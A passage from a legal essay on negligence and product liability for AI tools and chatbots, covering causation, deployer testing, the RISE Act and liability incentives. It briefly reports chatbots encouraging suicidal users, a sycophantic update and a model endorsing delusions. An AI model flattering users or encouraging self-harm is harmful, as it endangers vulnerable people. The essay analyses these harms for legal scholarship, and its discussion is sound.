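| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears contain an abnormality | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

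In the brain bleed case, participants judged radiologists who disagreed with a correct AI significantly more harshly than those who had no AI. They were not significantly more lenient toward radiologists who made the same mistake as the AI. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more lenient in both cases, though less so in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI "gets everything perfect" and are more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes.

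Participants read short descriptions and did not sit through a trial with competing experts, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The differences between the groups are more informative, and they suggest that a radiologist has a weaker defense if the developer never measured error rates, and so has a strong practical reason to demand them.

The findings also give doctors a reason to agree with the tool. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that earlier US experiments suggest lay jurors more often hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. In one of those experiments, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), 2,000 US adults judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation. If doctors follow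 the tool to protect themselves from lawsuits, they no longer provide the independent judgment that justifies warning them instead of their patients.

A hospital may be able to reduce this pressure by having radiologists read each scan twice. In a follow-up study with 282 participants, nearly 75 percent thought that a radiologist who missed an abnormality after reading the scan once had fallen short of the standard of care, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read the scan twice and missed the same abnormality. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when the AI has also missed the abnormality. A second reading also takes time that radiologists could spend on other patients.

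### Whether a doctor can catch the AI's errors

Even a doctor who wants to think independently may not be able to tell when the tool is wrong. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) considers AI that makes recommendations to a person, who then decides what to do. Such tools are often valuable because they find patterns that people cannot see. But a doctor who can't see the pattern will also have trouble recognizing an error, so the error is not really foreseeable to the doctor.

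Selbst worries that injured people will regularly lose as a result. Negligence law makes someone pay only if more care could have prevented the harm. When a tool is wrong in a predictable percentage of cases and its user cannot tell which ones, the user has not been careless. The *NEJM AI* experiment gives this some support. Participants sided with the patient least often, 34 percent of the time, when they learned that the AI had also missed the bleed and that 1 percent of the scans it cleared contained an abnormality. They may have excused the radiologist because the error seemed unavoidable.

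A patient could instead sue the tool's developer under product liability. Selbst does not want that to replace the doctor's duty, because professionals could then escape responsibility "by buying a fancier computer." Selbst would prefer legislation requiring developers, at a minimum, to make their systems transparent and interpretable, so users can again take meaningful care.

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, is more concerned with how developers benefit from having a "human in the loop", a person involved in a particular decision that an algorithm helps to make. Developers and regulators often rely on these people to catch mistakes, but the people usually don't know the range of decisions the AI can make or the ways it can malfunction. When something goes wrong, the developer can blame them. Tschider argues that people have become the safety feature in otherwise unsafe systems,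 and wants to move liability toward those who design and test the AI.

These arguments do not apply equally to every tool. When a tool outlines a possible bleed on a scan, a radiologist can look at that spot and often see whether the tool is right. Checking a scan that the tool has cleared is harder, because the radiologist has to search the whole image. When a tool predicts a heart attack from a pattern in thousands of blood measurements, the doctor has almost nothing to check.

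For a tool like that, a patient could argue under the Restatement's exception that the developer had reason to know the doctor could not reduce the risk. But a direct warning would help very little, since the patient understands the prediction even less than the doctor does. The developer would then have to reduce the risk through better design and more thorough testing.

### A chatbot sold directly to the public

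A person who signs up for a chatbot at home deals directly with the developer, so none of the reasons for the learned intermediary doctrine applies. The user has no professional relationship that a warning could disturb, and the developer can display a warning during any conversation.

A developer might argue that parents are the intermediaries for teenagers. That would stretch the doctrine a long way, because parents usually have no special knowledge of AI and often can't see the conversations. A therapist who recommends a chatbot to a patient fits the doctrine better. But the patient may talk to the chatbot every night and see the therapist for only an hour a week, much like the patients who saw doctors about birth control pills once a year.

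Ordinary users also need different information from what a system card usually provides. Few will read a long technical report, and most would learn very little from a percentage from a test of self-harm instructions. The developer would have to translate the result into something users can act on. For example, if a developer finds that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, it could tell users so on the screen when a conversation becomes long and suggest starting a new one.

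Even a clear warning has limits here. A doctor who reads that a drug can harm the retina can examine the patient's eyes, but a user who believes a delusion may not be able to act on a warning that the chatbot sometimes agrees with delusions. With no expert to catch problems that a warning doesn't prevent, the developer has to rely more on the chatbot's design and on the tests that show whether the design works.

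### A model inside a company's customer chatbot

Many chatbots belong to businesses that buy access to another company's model. An airline might give a model its policies and put the resulting chatbot on its website. The airline stands between the developer and the customer, but no employee considers each answer before the customer reads it. Courts should therefore hesitate to treat the airline like a prescribing doctor. The rules on sophisticated intermediaries and component parts fit better.

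The airline knows its own policies, its customers and their complaints, but it usually can't see how the developer trained the model or what changed in the latest version. To use the model carefully, the airline would need a system card that reports how often the model contradicts documents it has been given, what it does when those documents don't contain an answer, and how easily users can get it to violate its instructions.

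The best-known decision about such a business comes from a small-claims tribunal in Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. On a page linked in that reply, Air Canada stated that customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36 and applied for the discount within days, but did not get it.

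In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate," and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights should have cost.

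Rivers did not say what tests the airline should have run, and he did not need to, because Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked. One employee could probably have found this error in an afternoon by asking the chatbot about each policy and comparing its answers with the website. The airline had a limited number of policies and had already written down the correct answers, so this failure was unusually easy to test for.

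The decision has little authority elsewhere. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the chatbot may not have used AI. Canadian law also let Moffatt recover a purely financial loss for negligent misrepresentation. Still, an American deployer would be unwise to rely on Air Canada's argument, because a company that puts a chatbot on its website chooses its purpose and profits from using it.

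### What a deployer has to test

A deployer should test what the developer could not have tested, beginning with how the system performs on the deployer's own patients or customers. It cannot repeat all of the developer's evaluations, and reasonable care should not require it to.

Suppose a tool flags 90 percent of scans that contain a brain bleed and correctly clears 90 percent of those that don't. The invented figures below show what would happen to 1,000 scans at two hospitals:

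| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 100 | 20 |
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of flagged scans that are normal | 50% | 84% |
| Share of cleared scans with a missed bleed | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The tool works equally well in both hospitals, but half of its alarms are false at Hospital A and more than four-fifths at Hospital B, because bleeds are rarer there. Radiologists at Hospital B might start to ignore its alarms. If the developer tested the tool only at hospitals like A, its system card would mislead Hospital B unless B checked the figures against its own patients. In practice, the tool may also detect fewer bleeds at a hospital with different scanners or older patients.

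This has happened with a widely used model that Epic, which sells medical records software, offered hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a study published in 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. Its overall accuracy was much lower than Epic had reported. The researchers used records that the hospital already had, so such a test needs staff time and expertise but puts no patient at risk.

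Many hospitals do something similar, but far from all. A 2025 survey analysis in *Health Affairs* by Paige Nong and colleagues found that 61 percent of US hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had checked them for bias. A patient could cite the 61 percent figure to argue that local testing is affordable and fairly common. A small rural hospital could reply that it has no data scientists and too few cases to learn much from a local test. It might reasonably rely on results from a larger hospital with similar patients, or ask the developer to run the test.

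Deployers also change a system's behavior with their own instructions, documents and tools. A developer may have tested a model's knowledge of medicines without knowing that a pharmacy would tell it to be cheerful and brief, which could lead it to leave out a serious side effect. Only the pharmacy can test the model with those instructions before customers use it. Mistakes can do more harm when a deployer lets a model act. While a chatbot that misstates a refund policy may cost one customer some money, one that can change prescriptions can injure people before anyone reads the conversation.

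Finally, a deployer has to test again after updates. A developer may replace the underlying model, and the pharmacy's instructions that worked with the old version may fail with the new one. The pharmacy could keep a few hundred realistic questions with agreed answers, rerun them whenever the model changes and save the results. The pharmacy can do this only if the developer announces changes or lets deployers stay on an old version for a while. A developer that changes a model without notice will find it harder to blame the deployer for not testing the new version.

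Deployers and developers will often both be at fault. If a hospital skipped its local test and the developer left out error rates it should have measured, the patient may be able to sue both. In most states, a jury could divide responsibility between them.

### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced on June 12, 2025, would give developers much more protection than the learned intermediary doctrine does. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for a product's errors when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional must hold a license or similar authorization and exercise independent judgment.

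The developer would have to meet several conditions:

- It must publish a model card that describes its evaluation methods, performance measures, training data sources and known limits.
- It must also publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the system's behavior. It could remove trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety and it explained each removal in writing.
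- It must give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, ways the product can fail and appropriate uses.
- It must update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way the product can fail. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes.

The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct, and state-law claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation would survive.

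The bill's 30-day rule would have given Sterling Drug far less time than the years it took to write to every doctor about Aralen. In other respects, the bill is generous to developers. A patient can now claim that a product was badly designed even if the developer adequately warned the doctor. The bill would remove that claim if the developer met the bill's conditions and was no worse than careless.

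It also does not set a minimum amount of testing. A developer must describe its evaluations at least as rigorously as its peers do, but it could do that with only a few tests. The developer must also disclose *known* limitations, but it may not know about a failure it never tested for. Publishing the methods would at least let professionals see which tests are missing and choose another product.

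The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis (2025) said that professionals would keep their legal duty to verify what an AI system produces. The bill therefore relies on professionals being able to check that output, which Selbst and Tschider doubt they can do. Patients might get around the immunity through the bill's definition of a learned professional, by arguing that a doctor who had no means of checking the tool did not exercise independent judgment. It is unclear from the bill whether that argument would work.

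A learned intermediary rule would not affect most of the current chatbot lawsuits, because Adam Raine and Allan Brooks were not clients of a professional who used ChatGPT.

The bill has made no visible progress. The American Institute of Physics's tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* lists no companion bill in the House. The proposed starting date, December 1, 2025, has passed, and the bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that Senate negotiators have since discussed a duty for developers to design against catastrophic risks.

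## Proving that the missing test would have prevented the harm

A patient who proves that a hospital or developer should have run a test must also prove that running it would have prevented the injury. This is difficult when nobody knows what the test would have found. Many courts also refuse to treat a failure to test as a wrong in its own right.

### Failure to test as a separate claim

Mildred Valentine received silicone breast implants in California in January 1975, and doctors diagnosed her with lupus, an autoimmune disease, around 1976. She and her husband sued Baxter Healthcare and others. The first jury rejected their strict liability claims and found that Baxter had been negligent, but could not agree on whether the negligence had caused her injuries. A second jury found that Baxter had not been negligent in designing or making the implants. Nine of its twelve jurors thought Baxter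 had been negligent in testing or inspecting them, but only eight thought that negligence had caused her injuries, one fewer than California requires.

The trial judge then ruled for Baxter, and the California Court of Appeal agreed. Justice Reardon (1999), in *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.*, wrote that the duty to test "has no significance apart from" a product's design, manufacture and warnings. If all of those are adequate, skipping a test injures nobody. The Valentines argued that long-term tests would have revealed dangers scientists did not yet know about. Reardon replied that their argument would base liability on "the unknown outcome of testing that was not done."

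Reardon relied on *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Esther Kociemba blamed Searle's contraceptive device for her infertility. The jury found Searle negligent in failing to test the device and failing to warn of its risks, but not in designing or making it. The judge set aside the finding on testing, because the duty to test was only part of the duties to design, manufacture and warn with care.

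Bexis, who writes on the same blog for drug and device makers as Yeary, lists 151 decisions from 1972 to 2025 that reject a separate claim for failure to test. The list is partisan and includes some lawsuits twice, but it leaves little doubt that most courts reject such a claim.

A few courts disagree. In *Combs v. Luitpold Pharmaceuticals* (2020), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, two patients said that Injectafer, an iron injection, had caused dangerously low phosphate levels. Texas law, which applied, presumes that a drug's warnings are adequate if federal regulators approved them. The court had already dismissed one patient's warning claims for that reason, so a separate testing claim was valuable to her. The court allowed that claim, citing *Borel* for an independent duty to test. The patients alleged that regulators had raised the phosphate problem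 with the companies in 2006, and that a study had later found low phosphate in 51 percent of 78 patients. The court also let them seek punitive damages.

Plaintiffs can't count on this result even in Texas, where, according to Yeary, a federal court reached the "exact opposite conclusion" in 2023. California also seems unlikely to move toward *Combs*. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, Justice Groban (2026) wrote for the California Supreme Court that precedent supports limiting a manufacturer's duty of care to providing products free from defects. That case was about an alleged delay in developing a safer drug, but the same reasoning would count against a claim based on missing tests alone.

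The majority rule affects how most people suing over AI write their complaints more than whether they can sue. The Raines claim that GPT-4o had a defective design and inadequate warnings, and they use the missing tests to explain why. Massachusetts's highest court allowed this use of testing evidence in a 1998 breast implant case on Bexis's list. But a plaintiff who can show that a developer ran too few tests, and can't identify anything wrong with the system, will lose almost everywhere.

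The rule may be less of an obstacle if a court treats a chatbot as a service, as the judge in *K.G.M.* treated social media. The plaintiff would then rely on ordinary negligence and could argue that the careless act was releasing the chatbot untested. A federal appeals court came close to this view in a 2014 drug case, when it called failure to test one omission in "an overall negligent sale." The plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

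### The chain from the test to the injury

Suppose a chatbot encouraged a suicidal user, who died, and a jury decides that the developer should have run the test from the worked example, which catches 60 percent of such flaws. The jury doesn't have to estimate whether the chatbot had the flaw, because the conversation shows that it did. But it does have to consider whether the developer would have acted on a bad result and whether that action would have saved this user. If the chances were 90 percent and 70 percent, the chance that the test would have prevented the death is:

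0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.378, or about 38 percent

The plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a chance above 50 percent. Each step in this example is more likely than not, but the plaintiff loses because all three have to be true, and the chance of that is below 50 percent. If the three steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of almost 80 percent for the plaintiff to win.

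Small changes in the facts can reverse the result:

| Situation | Testing finds the flaw | Developer acts | Action saves the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 90% | 70% | 38% |
| Reasonable care required two different tests | 84% | 90% | 70% | 53% |
| The developer would have kept the chatbot off the market | 60% | 90% | 100% | 54% |
| The user would probably have turned to a similar chatbot | 60% | 90% | 40% | 22% |

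In the worked example, reasonable care required two tests. A plaintiff who proves this also has a better case on causation, if the second test would have caught some of the flaws that the first one missed.

Evidence that a developer ignored warnings can help the plaintiff win punitive damages, but it also suggests that the developer might have ignored a bad test result, in which case the test would not have prevented the harm. OpenAI's behavior in April 2025 could support either side, because it released the sycophantic update despite some testers' doubts but began withdrawing it within days. A court could avoid rewarding indifference by asking what a careful developer would have done with the result.

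Jurors are unlikely to multiply probabilities. Ramakrishnan notes that they usually decide breach and causation together in one general verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weaker evidence of causation. In *Valentine*, the verdict form asked about testing and causation separately, which revealed the missing ninth vote. A developer's lawyers would have good reason to ask for separate questions.

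### Running the missing test after the harm

Reardon's objection that nobody knows how a missing test would have turned out is weaker for AI than it was for breast implants. If a developer has kept the version of the model that the plaintiff used, an expert can run the missing test on it now, whereas nobody could go back to 1975 and begin a long-term study of Mildred Valentine's implants. The Raines already have something close to such a test result, because GPT-4o scored lower when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations.

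An expert could also make the change the developer might have made, then send the altered model the user's messages. If the model no longer encourages suicide, the plaintiff has some evidence that the change would have worked. The evidence is imperfect because the user would have replied differently to different answers.

The expert knows what went wrong, so they could easily write a test that is certain to find it. A jury should trust the result more if the test was public before the harm or the developer had planned to run it. The plaintiff also needs the original instructions and safety filters, because the same model can behave differently without them. A sensible plaintiff would ask the court early on to order the developer to preserve all of this.

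AI plaintiffs may also find it easier than the Valentines did to prove that there was a flaw to find. By the second trial in *Valentine*, researchers had completed more than 30 controlled studies of women with implants, and none had found a statistically significant risk of diseases like lupus, so more testing might well have found nothing. Bexis's list also includes *Jones v. Ortho* (1985), in which a California court refused to presume that missing studies of a contraceptive would have shown that it caused the plaintiff's injury. If a transcript shows a chatbot encouraging suicide, the court doesn't have to presume that a flaw existed, but the parties can still dispute whether a reasonable test would have found it and whether the user would have died anyway.

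### Weil's argument and Ramakrishnan's reply

Weil thinks these problems of proof are a reason to adopt strict liability. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that a plaintiff who proves inadequate testing must still show that proper testing would have prevented the injury. AI models are so opaque that nobody can trace a harmful answer back to a missing test. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would have to prove that the model caused the injury, but not what a test would have found or how the developer would have responded.

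Opacity may be a smaller part of the problem than Weil suggests. An expert can test a model without understanding its inner workings, just as the developer could have. Ramakrishnan similarly points out that courts in negligence cases judge human mistakes without explaining what happened in anyone's brain. Guessing what a company would have done with a test result is hard, but it would be just as hard if the model were transparent.

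Ramakrishnan's main reply is that courts often relax the rules of proof when applying them strictly would make a whole category of deserving plaintiffs lose. The best-known example in failure-to-warn cases is the heeding presumption, under which a court assumes that the plaintiff would have followed an adequate warning. Without it, the plaintiff would have to prove how they would have reacted to a warning they never saw. Not every state accepts the presumption.

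Ramakrishnan also relies on *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a naval hospital told a patient to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. She developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to prove that the excess dose had caused the disease, since the drug might have caused it at a normal dose. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that an overdose is careless because it makes certain harms more likely. If one of those harms occurs, a judge or jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

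The same reasoning fits a missing AI test quite well. Failing to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users is careless because it makes the chatbot more likely to encourage one of them to attempt suicide. If this happens, a court following *Zuchowicz* could let the jury infer that the failure to test caused the harm.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be even more useful to the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases, because the California Supreme Court decided it. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw what happened. The court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, reasoning that a lifeguard would have provided both protection and evidence of what happened. A missing evaluation similarly deprives users of protection and their families of evidence.

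Some courts have been even more generous to plaintiffs. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain didn't turn back to look for a crew member who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. The court allowed the claim even though a search might well have failed.

In the earlier example, if the court presumed that the developer's action would have saved the user, the plaintiff's chance would rise from 38 to 54 percent. If it also presumed that the developer would have acted on a bad result, the plaintiff would have to prove only that the test would have found the flaw, which was 60 percent likely. The developer could still offer evidence against either presumption.

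I find Ramakrishnan's reply persuasive for clear failures, but it depends on courts extending these rules to AI, and none appears to have done so for a missing test. California courts could follow either *Haft* or *Jones* and *Valentine*. Most of the rules Ramakrishnan cites also only get a plaintiff's case to a jury, which may still decide the test would have made no difference.

Plaintiffs can improve their chances by running the missing test on the old model themselves. The American Law Institute's Restatement says many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's fault is clear, especially if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence reasonably available. A family that instead asked the court to assume the test's result would have a weaker claim to that leniency.

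Strict liability might not remove the problem of proving causation either. Suppose a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Whatever the liability rule, it may be unclear whether the chatbot caused the death. In a negligence case, proof that the developer was careless could persuade the judge to let a jury decide. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might dismiss more of these cases for weak evidence of causation under strict liability.

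### The behavioral malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule would help plaintiffs who can show that a model behaved terribly but can't show which precaution the developer omitted. It would apply when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly violates legitimate expectations of safety. The proposal's examples include encouraging a user to commit suicide and endorsing the plainly false beliefs of someone with psychosis.

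Ramakrishnan reasons that such behavior strongly suggests the developer was careless, either because it failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or because it knew about the risk and released the model anyway.

In the milder version of the rule, the behavior would be enough to get the plaintiff's case to a jury, which could infer carelessness but would not have to. Courts already allow this inference in some accidents under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." A stronger version would require the jury to find the developer careless unless the developer proved otherwise.

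Either version would shift the need for testing evidence from the plaintiff to the developer. At present, the plaintiff has to find the developer's test plans and results, understand them and explain what was missing. Under the rule, the developer would have to bring those records to court to rebut the inference. Under the stronger version, a developer that had not tested for the failure would have very little evidence to offer.

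The rule deals with breach, and Ramakrishnan assumes that the plaintiff has enough evidence of causation. But the rule could also make causation easier to prove. If the careless act is releasing a model with a dangerous tendency, the plaintiff doesn't have to show what a particular test would have found. The jury would mainly have to decide whether the user would have been safe if the developer had not released the model in that condition.

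One objection is that if a transcript were enough to win, plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate, and the public might never learn how the company tested its model. Lawsuits over dangerous products often reveal internal documents, which can damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

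Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person with a strong claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits others. Plaintiffs would still want the documents, because proof of serious wrongdoing can increase damages. The Raines and several other families have already made detailed allegations about rushed testing. But plaintiffs who accept an early settlement may never see the documents.

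A harder objection is that an awful answer doesn't always mean the developer was careless. A model that fails once in 50 million conversations could pass any affordable test and still eventually encourage someone's suicide. In *Walters*, Judge Cason refused to infer carelessness from a false statement. The malfunction rule is narrower than the one she rejected, because it covers only extreme behavior and lets the developer defend itself. Still, the inference should be weaker if the developer can show that the behavior was extremely rare or that the user worked hard to produce it.

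For that reason, the milder version seems the better starting point. It would get the Raines' case to a jury without requiring the jury to rule against a developer whose records were merely incomplete. Neither version would help much with subtler failures, such as a tool that misses slightly more brain bleeds than it should, because one missed bleed is weak evidence of how carefully the developer tested the tool.

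### Finding an independent expert

Without a malfunction rule, most plaintiffs will need an expert to say what a careful developer would have tested, to run the missing test, and to defend the result under cross-examination. Walters lost partly because he had no such expert.

Probably few people could do this work independently, though nobody seems to have counted them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so many of the people who have tested one before release work, or used to work, for a potential defendant. Former employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. Outside evaluation groups rely on developers for early access and could lose it by testifying against one. University researchers are freer to testify, but few have seen how a company decides that a model is ready for release.

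An expert also has to connect the missing test to something wrong with the product. In a 2022 boat case on Bexis's list, a federal court in Virginia rejected failure to test as an independent claim and then excluded an expert's opinion about testing as unhelpful. An expert who said only that OpenAI should have tested for longer might face the same objection, but a court would find it much harder to exclude one who showed that a particular test exposes GPT-4o's behavior in long conversations.

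Running these tests is expensive, especially if the expert needs access to a model that the developer no longer offers. The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases can share the cost, but someone with a small claim against a local business usually can't.

A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. In the federal breast implant litigation, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists, who reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused autoimmune disease. The judge in charge of the ChatGPT cases could ask a neutral laboratory to run the disputed tests on the original GPT-4o. All the families and OpenAI could then use the results.

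## How liability changes the incentive to test and to publish

A developer's best defense in a lawsuit is test results showing that it looked hard for a danger and dealt with it. But if the results show that it found the danger and released the model anyway, they become the plaintiff's best evidence. A developer can avoid creating that evidence by never running the test, so the threat of liability may discourage the testing it is supposed to encourage.

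### Shavell's model

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when liability leads a company to look for risks as hard as it should. In economic terms, a company should look if the harm it can expect to prevent exceeds the cost of looking and of fixing what it finds. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the risk, so it looks whenever that is worthwhile. A negligence rule produces the same result if courts judge the company by what it should have learned. If they consider only what it actually knew, the company may save money by not looking.

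Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new chatbot has a dangerous flaw. A $2 million test would certainly find the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. If the developer releases the chatbot with the flaw, it will cause injuries worth $100 million in damages.

A developer that tests pays $2 million for the test and has a 20 percent chance of paying $30 million for the fix, so testing costs an average of $8 million. The cost of not testing depends on what the law counts as knowledge and on what plaintiffs can prove:

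- If only actual knowledge counts, a developer that doesn't test knows of no flaw and owes nothing. Not testing costs nothing, so ignorance pays.
- If constructive knowledge counts, the developer is liable for a flaw it should have found. Not testing costs 20 percent of $100 million, or $20 million, so the developer tests.
- If constructive knowledge counts but plaintiffs can prove what the test would have shown only 25 percent of the time, not testing costs $5 million, and ignorance pays again.

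Testing breaks even if plaintiffs succeed 40 percent of the time, because 40 percent of $20 million is the $8 million that testing costs. Injured people who never sue or can't find an expert count as failures here, so the real success rate could easily be lower than that. For rarer flaws, plaintiffs have to succeed more often to make testing worthwhile. If the chance of a flaw were only 5 percent, testing would cost $3.5 million on average and not testing would cost at most $5 million, so plaintiffs would have to succeed 70 percent of the time.

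American courts usually count constructive knowledge, meaning what a developer should have known, so avoiding tests might help a developer mainly because, in practice, this is probably hard to prove. A developer that never looked for a danger is also much less likely to face punitive damages.

### The evidence from toxic products

Some of the best evidence that companies avoid finding out about risks comes from the chemical industry. Wagner (1997) argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* that courts had made ignorance the rational choice. A plaintiff who blames a chemical for a cancer has to produce research showing that the chemical can cause it. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research, and if it does none, the plaintiff usually loses, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance."

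A manufacturer that does the research faces a "penalty for knowledge." The state-of-the-art defense may not protect it, because some states reject the defense and plaintiffs often choose where to sue. A jury might also decide that the testing fell slightly short, and the plaintiff could then use any bad results against the company.

Wagner thinks Shavell was wrong to assume that plaintiffs have other ways to get the information they need. If Wagner is right, the success rate in the chatbot example would be well below 40 percent.

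A 1984 study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, supports part of Wagner's argument. About 80 percent of the 48,523 unregulated chemicals in commerce had no toxicity data, although one or two tests could have provided a basic screening. Researchers had tested drugs and pesticides considerably more, because the law generally required it. Among the unregulated chemicals, they had tested those made in large quantities no more often than the rest. This is evidence against the view that liability encourages testing, because a widely used chemical can injure more people and should expose its maker to more lawsuits.

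The figures can't show how much of this was due to liability. Wagner blames the courts only in part, and also mentions that consumers assume products are safe, competitors can use published research for free, and managers may have moved to other jobs before anyone falls ill. Testing a chemical for its potential to cause cancer was also expensive, costing $2 million to $4 million by 1996.

Another law professor, Margaret Berger, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Eliminating General Causation*, which explained why a company might rationally decide not to test its products or disclose what it found. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, still saw a mismatch between liability rules and corporate responsibility.

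Wagner's argument applies mainly to diseases that appear years after exposure and have many possible causes. When an injury happens quickly and has an obvious source, the plaintiff doesn't need the manufacturer's research. A chatbot that encourages someone's suicide leaves a transcript, so its developer gains much less from ignorance than a chemical company does.

Other AI harms, like those from toxic chemicals, are hard to detect in any individual case. Suppose a companion chatbot makes lonely teenagers slightly lonelier, or a diagnostic tool misses slightly more cancers in one group of patients. Someone would have to compare thousands of users or patients to find the problem, and the developer may be the only one with the data. Developers therefore have the most reason not to study these harms.

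### How jurors treat a company that studied the risk

A developer may find a risk and reasonably decide not to remove it, because the fix would cost more than the harm it would prevent. Negligence law is supposed to allow this, but jurors may punish the company for making the calculation.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with almost 500 people eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident in which the carmaker had decided against a safety improvement. The scenarios differed in whether the company had analyzed the risk first, and how. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed risk against cost, and even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. They awarded larger sums when the company had assigned a higher value to a human life in its calculations, apparently because they used that figure as a starting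 point.

Real verdicts prompted the study. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a car fire, partly because the company had compared the cost of burn injuries with the cost of a safer design. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened. Chrysler had calculated that a better latch would cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling. Viscusi suspects that jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's life and ignore how unlikely the accident was in any one van. A judge later cut the General Motors award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court overturned the Chrysler award.

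The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the finding but doubted Viscusi's view that hindsight explained it. Every participant knew that the accident had happened, so hindsight alone should not have made one group harsher than another. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun suggests that jurors may object morally to trading safety for money. He also warns that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials, where jurors deliberate together.

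Instructions from the judge may not help much. In later experiments by Viscusi (2002), mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, and they did not follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages. But the size of their awards depended on how the company presented its analysis.

The companies in the 2000 study had all decided against the safety improvement, so none of this shows that jurors punish a company for finding a flaw and fixing it. An AI developer would be in a similar position to those companies if it wrote a memo weighing the subscriptions it would lose by making a chatbot less agreeable against the number of users it expected to be harmed.

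But a developer that orders a test can't be sure it will be able to fix what the test finds. Suppose the fix in the chatbot example fails one time in ten, and a jury that sees the test results doubles the award to $200 million. Testing would then cost $12 million on average instead of $8 million. Plaintiffs suing over an untested chatbot would have to succeed 60 percent of the time, up from 40 percent, for testing to be cheaper.

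### Internal research in the Meta litigation

The lawsuits over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram have given executives an expensive example of internal research becoming evidence. Tennessee accused Meta of ignoring its own findings about harm to teenagers, according to The News International's *Meta accused of disregarding teen harm research in landmark child safety trial* (2026). At a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, a coalition of states accused Meta of hiding research on addiction. The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026) reports that the court heard about one internal document calling young users "the best ones" and another describing teenagers as "hooked."

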